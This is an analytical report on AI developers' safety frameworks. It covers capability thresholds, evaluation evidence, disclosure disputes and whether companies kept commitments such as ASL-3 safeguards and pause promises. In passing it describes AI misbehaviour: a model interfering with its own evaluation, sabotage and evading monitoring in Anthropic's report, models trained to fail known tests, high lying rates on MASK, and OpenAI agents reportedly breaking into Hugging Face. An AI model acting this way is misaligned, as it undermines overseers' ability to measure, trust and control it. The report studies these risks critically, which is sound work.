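The last three are especially hard to establish, because a failed test only shows that the model didn't succeed under the test's conditions. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous. They argue that evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do, while developers treat them as an upper bound. They make the point by adding missing words to developers' policies. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose".

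Some inability arguments are still useful, even though the criticism is right about what a test alone can prove. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to get a model to do something and it never comes close, that is good evidence that a novice won't succeed next month. The developer has to show how hard the testers tried and how far the model fell short.

The first claim in the list can also be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in some other way that nobody tested. It also points out that an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to carry them out, even though each would do poorly on the tests alone.

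Time pressure weakens the evidence. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix problems in the software that was testing it, and the company warned that a model with harmful goals could use such work to interfere with its own evaluation. It didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such goals.

A developer can say it has ruled out a threshold if the inability argument still holds after allowing for the errors it knows about. If the argument doesn't hold, the developer cannot rule the threshold out, but the model may still be below it. The tests may be too easy, or the developer may not have had time to run better ones. A cautious framework requires the stronger safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule the threshold out, while a permissive one requires them only once there is evidence that the model has crossed it.

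In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 60% of a set of tasks and a model completes 45%. A margin of 15 points looks comfortable. But the testers think better elicitation could add 10 points, and they expect improvements to the model and its tools to add another 8 before the next test:

45 + 10 + 8 = 63

The developer therefore can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The two allowances add up to 18 points, so the safety buffer should be 18 points and any score of 42% or more should trigger action.

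If the developer had allowed only 5 points for elicitation, the total would have been 58% and it could have announced that the model was below the threshold. An outsider who saw only the 45% couldn't tell which allowance the developer had used, if any. The measured score also depends on chance. If the test has 100 tasks, each an independent sample of the ability, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

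A narrower buffer could be justified, since the model may not gain the full amount from both sources. The best evidence for it would be a record of how much later elicitation raised the scores of earlier models.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold. A model would reach this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic meant this to include sustaining a long project, which is harder than completing a series of short tasks.

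Opus 4.6 had scored above the cutoffs on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could not use them to rule out the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better tools and scaffolding could, within three months, turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

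Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16. The company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Anthropic admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like.

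METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the same survey. Its most serious criticism was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result that was a poor basis for ruling anything out. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

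The follow-up questions were also one-sided. Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers suggested a more capable model, though some of the other eleven might have misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured staff to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "none of 16" should have been 15 people answering "unlikely" and one not answering.

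METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision. The decision was probably right, but the evidence Anthropic published was not enough to show that. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards although its system for choosing had broken down. He thought other developers' systems were worse.

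METR also questioned whether Anthropic had set its threshold in the right place. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. A model could therefore be well below the threshold and cause some of the danger the threshold was meant to guard against.

Anthropic responded to its uncertainty by preparing an extra report. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to meet a security standard, which it already met, and argue in writing that it had addressed the risks from models pursuing harmful goals. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such an argument for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after releasing the model.

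The report is about sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Its argument rests on the model's goals as well as its limited abilities. Anthropic argued that the model had no consistent harmful goals, would very probably have been unable to hide any it did have, and would have struggled to carry out an ambitious plan under the company's monitoring. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

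The sabotage report makes it easier to believe Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic was already doing most of what a model above the threshold would require, so it had little to gain by wrongly placing the model below it. However, the report leaves out deliberate misuse by people, and because it is about sabotage, it can't show whether automated research would make AI progress dangerously fast.

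Anthropic has since moved away from such yes-or-no decisions. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluation of the later Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. This suits a period when the company can't clearly rule out some abilities in its models, but it also makes wrong decisions harder for outsiders to identify, because a bad result can leave the overall conclusion unchanged.

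### The pressure to find an ability absent

Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy and led the 2026 rewrite. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant abilities, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under the old policy, crossing some of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

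He saw the process up close, and his account of the pressure does not flatter his employer. But he had also argued for removing the commitments that caused the pressure, which gave him a reason to emphasise the harm they did. Outsiders will find it harder to trust his view that the pressure led to no unreasonable decision, because he was involved in the work.

Pressure can also change the outcome without anyone making an unreasonable decision. In the earlier example, the testers allowed 10 points for elicitation and 8 for progress, which took the total to 63%. If they had chosen 8 and 6 instead, the total would have been 59%, just below the threshold. Both figures would be easy to defend, so someone reviewing each separately might find nothing wrong. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the effect of pressure if the developer's estimates usually erred in the direction that saved it money.

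Collman and colleagues expect this pressure at every leading developer, because an honest estimate of the risk could discourage investors and attract regulators. They suspect this is one reason companies don't publish numerical estimates.

Anthropic reduced the pressure by weakening the consequences of admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Its staff can now be more candid about what a model can do, but the company is less constrained when they decide that a model has crossed one. A developer that wanted to keep a strict commitment could instead set the buffer and the pass marks before testing, and give the assessment to people who don't work on the product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the assessment and development teams. These measures would not remove the pressure on the executive who signs the decision, but they would make it harder for the executive to adjust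 the evidence.

### Five things a developer may not disclose

A developer can announce that a model is below every threshold and still leave out most of what outsiders need to check the claim.

| What the developer doesn't disclose | The question outsiders can't answer |
|---|---|
| The threshold's exact meaning | What would count as reaching it? |
| The result | How close did the model come? |
| The reasoning | Does the decision follow from the evidence? |
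| The model versions covered | Did anyone test the model that people are using? |
| Decisions on internal models | Is a more dangerous model already in use inside the company? |

Even a published threshold can be unclear. Anthropic's February 2026 policy added a threshold for AI research, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the rate of improvement, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI systems improve. The survey on Opus 4.6 showed that Anthropic's staff had similar trouble with the older threshold.

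A developer may not publish test results because it thinks a model doesn't need a report. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had found some risks below the threshold. Without published results for GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

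The reasoning matters most when the result is close or the tests have stopped being useful. METR could identify the problems with Anthropic's survey because the company had published the original answers and shared the questions. If Anthropic had written only that experts considered the model below the threshold, readers could not have known that five of the 16 had at first answered differently.

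Reused version names can make it unclear which model a test result describes. In May 2025 Google released an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name the earlier version had used, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". Google then revised the model card to call the earlier version "Experimental (03-25)" and the update "Preview (05-06)". Someone who had saved a test result under the original name could easily have applied it to the wrong model. Developers can also run their longest tests before a model is finished. Anthropic ran its biology trials with people on an earlier version of Opus 4.6, then used automated tests to check that the released model was similar. This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders can judge it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

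Decisions about internal models are the hardest to check because outsiders may not know the models exist. A developer that reports only on released models could use a much stronger one internally for months without telling anyone. In its sabotage report, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 was both its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Outsiders can use a dated, one-sentence statement like this to check whether the public assessment also covers the company's most capable internal system.

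### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the activist group PauseAI. Google advertised the model as the most capable yet but published no model card at the time. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations, and it had made similar promises in Seoul.

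When Fortune asked about the missing card, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported a week later, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company still hadn't published one. It also did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

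On 16 April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and wrote that a report on dangerous capability evaluations was "coming soon". Three weeks after the model's release, the public still could not see how it compared with Google's thresholds. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a release. Gülen explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

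Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests, which would mean it had given the public a model without knowing whether it was below the thresholds. Or it might have finished them and chosen to wait for the full release before publishing the results, in which case it was late only in telling people. Google could have settled this in one sentence by saying when it finished the tests and what decision it reached.

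A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The company told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers. In the reply quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the company didn't say whether AISI had done its testing before 25 March. The lawmakers had asked for this kind of detail, including the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. They also wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public could use it, which would have removed the argument about experimental models.

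Google was willing to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, before publishing evidence about it, and could defend the delay by relying on its own definition of a release. That is some reason to doubt that Google will keep a more demanding promise, though the delay doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google was more cautious when it introduced Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it held back Deep Think, a mode that reasons longer about hard problems, for further safety testing. The dispute arose over an updated version of Deep Think that Google released on 12 February 2026.

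Gallagher's article describes what happened next from the perspective of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework required new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these had found the mode safe to release.

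The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Google's announcement supports the inference, since the company said that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had first appeared in Deep Think the previous week (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier answer, unless by "core intelligence" it meant something other than the model itself.

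Performance rose less than the Midas Project's comparison suggests, because the 31.1% was for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists 45.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think, so the update raised Deep Think's score from 45.1% to 84.6%. That still looks like a material increase. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, so the score was a reason for Google to evaluate the model again but was not evidence that it had reached a threshold.

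Google may well have done enough testing. It said in its second reply that it ran new evaluations, and if it ran them on the new model, the complaint is mainly about publication. But for a week outsiders had only the assessment of an older model, and Google had told them that this assessment applied. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives its publication date only as February 2026, which is too imprecise to show what happened in a particular week. Google could have ended the dispute by stating which model Deep Think was running on and when it had tested that model.

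### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed account of where a model failed while helping with a virus could show an attacker which steps to learn elsewhere. A description of gaps in monitoring could help someone avoid it. Published test questions can end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. A developer could also train a model to fail the known questions without removing the underlying ability. And results can reveal commercial secrets, such as a new training method or an unreleased model.

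A developer can usually remove the sensitive part and publish the rest. Anthropic published its virology scores and pass marks without the full tasks. It also redacted parts of its sabotage report, either because they could help someone misuse a model or because they would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. Its technical staff could read the full text, and the company said it would show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR saw a version with five redacted passages restored. Asking reviewers about the redactions helps prevent a developer from removing an embarrassing passage and claiming it is dangerous.

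Developers can still confidentially share much of what they redact. They already share one virology test with each other through the Frontier Model Forum without making the questions public. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR found that this material made the risk look lower, and that Anthropic's published summaries were generally consistent with it. METR also discovered the missing survey answer, which the public could not have found. The public still has to trust the reviewer, and the arrangement works only if the reviewer can publish its disagreements. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but did not.

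The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models and gives the company only general guidance and high-level metrics, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Redacted results would give the public very little information, and even the developer can't examine all the evidence behind its own decision. Outsiders can reasonably ask which model the agency tested and when, and whether it raised concerns that remain unresolved.

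Developers have much weaker reasons to keep secret what a threshold means, which models were covered, when the tests were run and what was decided. None of this information would help someone build a weapon, and a released model is no longer a commercial secret. Disclosing it would also have answered most of the questions about the two Gemini releases.

Decisions about internal models are harder to disclose, because announcing a model can reveal a company's release plans to competitors. But the developer could share its decision with a government body or an outside reviewer immediately and publish it later. It could also state publicly and regularly whether any internal model is substantially more capable than those it has reported on. Competitors would learn a little from this, but they probably already assume that the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.

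A developer may also keep quiet because openness attracts criticism. METR and Mowshowitz could point out specific faults in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had described it. They would have had almost nothing to criticise if a company had published only one reassuring sentence. A lack of identified faults is therefore not evidence that one developer made a better decision than another.

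## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each had a model reach or come close to a level at which the company had promised to act, so outsiders can now compare those promises with what the companies did. Anthropic had also promised to pause, but it withdrew that promise before any model had tested it.

### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

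Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic to stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights against most attackers not backed by a state. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures that were just as strong. If that wasn't possible, it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights.

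Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger these rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on proxy tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It called this step proactive because it had not determined that the model needed the safeguards, but its policy required them because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

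Anthropic had started early, deciding after it released Sonnet 3.7 to put the safeguards on its next leading model whether or not that model turned out to need them. The safeguards included classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons, a bug bounty for jailbreaks and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second (both invented figures), a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic had also expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, and it reported that the actual share was 5.2%.

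The dispute is about an amendment made on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, the only insiders the security standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined by Anthropic as anyone with persistent access to systems that process model weights or the ability to request temporary access. The definition doesn't require any particular skill, so it could cover an ordinary engineer. Anthropic did not publish how many employees it covers. The change may also matter for outside attacks, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account.

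Anthropic described the amendment as minor. It argued that the danger at this threshold comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for the weapons threshold, but it would have been more convincing months earlier. Because of the timing, critics suspected that Anthropic could not meet its old standard and had lowered it to avoid a breach.

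Holden Karnofsky's later account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gives the suspicion some support. He recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even technical staff with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks the company would probably meet the less demanding interpretation even without its limits on outgoing data. This does not prove a breach, since Anthropic might have had temporary measures in place. The company could settle the question by publishing its security assessment against the old wording and the date on which it decided it could not rule out having reached the threshold.

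Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include tests that would give early warning. Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that when Anthropic released Opus 4, it had published capability thresholds for the next level but not those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic explicitly decided to drop the promise in March 2025, less than two months before the release.

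### OpenAI prepares for High capability in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. It repeated its promise not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks, even if this meant delaying a launch or turning off features.

OpenAI trained its models to give the public general explanations of sensitive biology without step-by-step laboratory instructions. Monitors on all its products that used frontier models blocked suspicious answers and could send them to human reviewers. To test these defences, OpenAI paired biologists with people experienced in breaking AI safeguards, because few people have both skills. It had already put early versions of the defences on models such as o3, which was below the High threshold, and used what it learned to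 fix problems in its human review.

An OpenAI official said the company needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A system that stops 99% of dangerous requests would still let through 10 in every 1,000. But OpenAI did not say in its announcement what share of these requests its system should stop. In April, Stein-Perlman (2025) had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework did not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so "isn't much of a commitment".

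Outsiders can therefore credit OpenAI with preparing early but can't check whether it prepared enough. The announcement is also a weak test of the promise not to release, because OpenAI had rated no model High in biology at the time and so had no release to withhold.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI published an unusually precise rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when pressured to lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. This account comes from Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case against xAI.

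xAI answered that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, which often act on a user's behalf. There is something to xAI's position, since a test of lying in conversation may reveal little about how a model writes software. But xAI chose the test and the limit, and it could have written the exception into the rule a week earlier. If the framework did exempt specialised models, xAI's defence would be much stronger. Gallagher mentions no such exemption, though a campaign group would have little reason to look for one.

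xAI's next reported score was just inside the limit. Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" of 49% and describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. xAI may have made the model more honest because of the rule, or trained it until it passed. A score one point below the limit on a public test can't distinguish between the two.

### OpenAI's two cybersecurity decisions

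GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

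OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It had no robust test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has a worse problem than its fit with the text, because the safeguards may never become due if they depend on a model having an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure. A company can avoid this by assuming that the model may have the ability when it can't measure it. OpenAI disclosed the shortfall, and critics would have had much less to argue about if it hadn't. But it settled the ambiguity in its own favour and released the model.

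The developer was more cautious six months later. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

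OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It restricted network access, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, it paused only the work that fell short and described its measures as a way for development to continue safely. This narrower pause could still comply with the framework, either because OpenAI had already specified the Critical safeguards or because "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model is Critical. OpenAI did not address either point in its announcement, or say how much work it had paused or for how long.

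The decision is still better evidence than the June 2025 announcement, since OpenAI interrupted some of its work on an important model and told the public within a day. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to look careful. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI specified when it announced the decision that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. By September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so its caution in August was justified.

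### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the next version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

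Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the promise. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but moved stronger ones into its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor cannot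 make that argument. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's main stated reason is that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky adds a practical reason. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from states once its models reached the next thresholds, and its leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach them within two years. He saw no way to secure the weights in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company about as much. The prospect of such a delay also caused the pressure he described on Anthropic's threshold decisions.

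He also doubts that a pause would alert anyone. A developer may go a long time without being able to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from novices making weapons was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused work on the basis of such evidence, the world would have seen a false alarm and at least some competitors would have seen an opportunity.

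But a promise to act if a risk can't be ruled out is most useful when the evidence is uncertain. If developers wait for compelling evidence of danger, that evidence may come from an accident. Karnofsky's point better supports the claim that one company's pause would achieve little than the claim that the company's models are safe enough to continue with.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They doubted that publishing a risk report that showed inadequate safeguards would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises, and suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on its safety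 goals or to board approval for its most capable models. They still came to view the new version more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Other critics felt misled. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He considered keeping the old policy and later using its exception, but feared that other developers would learn they could drop their promises once these became inconvenient. They could learn the same thing from Anthropic's decision to rewrite the policy. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

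Anthropic withdrew the old promise before announcing that any model had reached the next thresholds, so there is no way to know whether it would have kept it. In November 2026, it delayed pretraining its next model even though its policy no longer required a pause. A written promise is therefore an imperfect guide to what a developer will do, since the developer may act less or more cautiously than it promised.

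### When a promise depends on rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

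These conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's old exception, which set no minimum level for the weakened safeguards. The public acknowledgement is also useful because outsiders could check whether OpenAI had made one.

The condition about overall risk is the weakest. For example, if a careless company's release created a 4% yearly chance of catastrophe, and four other developers then relaxed their safeguards and each added half a percentage point, the total would rise to 6%. Yet each of the four could argue that its own contribution wasn't meaningful, and those that relaxed later could point to those that relaxed earlier. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to consider how competitors are likely to respond when it judges whether an adjustment is safe.

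In the disputes over Claude Opus 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, no developer based its answer on what a rival had done. When Anthropic did weaken its promise because of competition, it rewrote the policy instead of invoking the exception for rivals' actions. Outsiders who watch only for formal use of such an exception could miss its most important effect, which is to make the promise conditional and therefore easier to abandon.

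### Signs that were visible beforehand

| Case | Earlier promise | What the developer did | Unresolved question | Sign visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards if it could not rule out the weapons threshold | Released Claude Opus 4 with them | Did it meet the security standard before narrowing it? | Detailed plans published seven months earlier |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | No release at High in biology without sufficient safeguards | Tried safeguards on models below High | How good is sufficient? | Safeguards already in use |
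| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment above 50% lying on MASK | Released a coding model at 71.9% | Did the rule cover coding models? | Full framework published six months late |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards at High in cybersecurity, on critics' reading | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that might fall short | Did the promise also depend on autonomy? | Complaints about vague safeguards in April 2025 |
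| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards weren't ready | Removed the promise | Would it have paused? | An exception for rivals, and no detailed ASL-4 safeguards |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Had it already specified them? | A published definition of Critical |

Safeguards built in advance seem to have been the most useful sign that a developer would keep its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had working protections against biological misuse before they were certain they needed them, and both could continue releasing models. Anthropic had no comparable way to protect its weights from states, and it dropped the promise that depended on doing so. The simplest explanation is that a promise is much easier to keep when the work is already done. Early safeguards therefore show that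 a developer can keep a promise without stopping, but they are little evidence of what it would do if it had to stop.

xAI did not follow its rule, even though the rule was precisely worded. The precise wording did let outsiders notice the conflict immediately and describe it in one sentence, whereas in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex they had to argue about what OpenAI had meant. Precision is better evidence of whether outsiders can detect a breach than of whether a breach will happen.

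Anthropic's exception for rivals was a sign that its promise to pause was weaker than it looked. But such a clause doesn't reliably predict whether a developer will pause, since OpenAI had a similar one and still paused some work on Astra. Published reasoning is just as hard to use for prediction. Anthropic explained itself at length both when it activated safeguards and when it removed a promise. The explanations helped outsiders see which parts of a decision were weak, but a developer that explains its decisions well may still make bad ones.

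Six cases from three companies can't show which of these signs is reliable. Suppose an observer decides that two of the six ended well and finds a sign that was present in exactly two. A sign unrelated to the outcomes would match them perfectly one time in 15. With four such signs, all unrelated to the outcomes and to each other, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 24%. The signs here aren't independent. The observer also has to decide what counts as ending well, and could easily do that after noticing the sign.

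The selection of cases is also biased. Companies announce the safeguards they activate and campaign groups look for broken promises, but if a developer quietly decides its model is below a threshold, that decision may never be counted as a case. Only the Astra decision involved an announced pause in work on a model, and OpenAI has not published how much that pause cost.

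## What published documents let outsiders judge

When a developer decides a model is below a threshold, outsiders have no new safeguard or pause to verify. They have to rely on what the developer publishes, mostly in system cards, and on scorecards in which other organisations compare developers.

### What a reader needs to know about a low score

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 47% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and concludes that the model is below its biological threshold. To check this, a reader needs to know what score would have worried the developer, how hard the testers tried to get a high score from the model, and how well human experts do on the same questions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It averages 63.7% when it has better scaffolding and looser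 limits on time and length, and only the best of five attempts counts. Another of their examples treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. By that standard, the developer could rule out the ability based on the first score but not the second.

STREAM is a standard for reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests. Its authors, who include researchers from METR, GovAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

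- threat relevance: which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer;
- test construction: the number and format of the questions, and who or what graded the answers;
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and time the model had;
- performance: average and best scores, the statistical uncertainty, and results under other conditions;
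- baselines: how well human experts did, and who they were;
- interpretation: the developer's conclusion, what results would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement.

The best score matters as well as the average, because one dangerous answer could be enough to help an attacker. A cutoff for ruling out an ability is much more persuasive if the developer set it before the test. Otherwise the developer could look at the result and set the cutoff just above it.

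A developer earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. All the information must be in one document so that readers don't have to search for it. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the system card.

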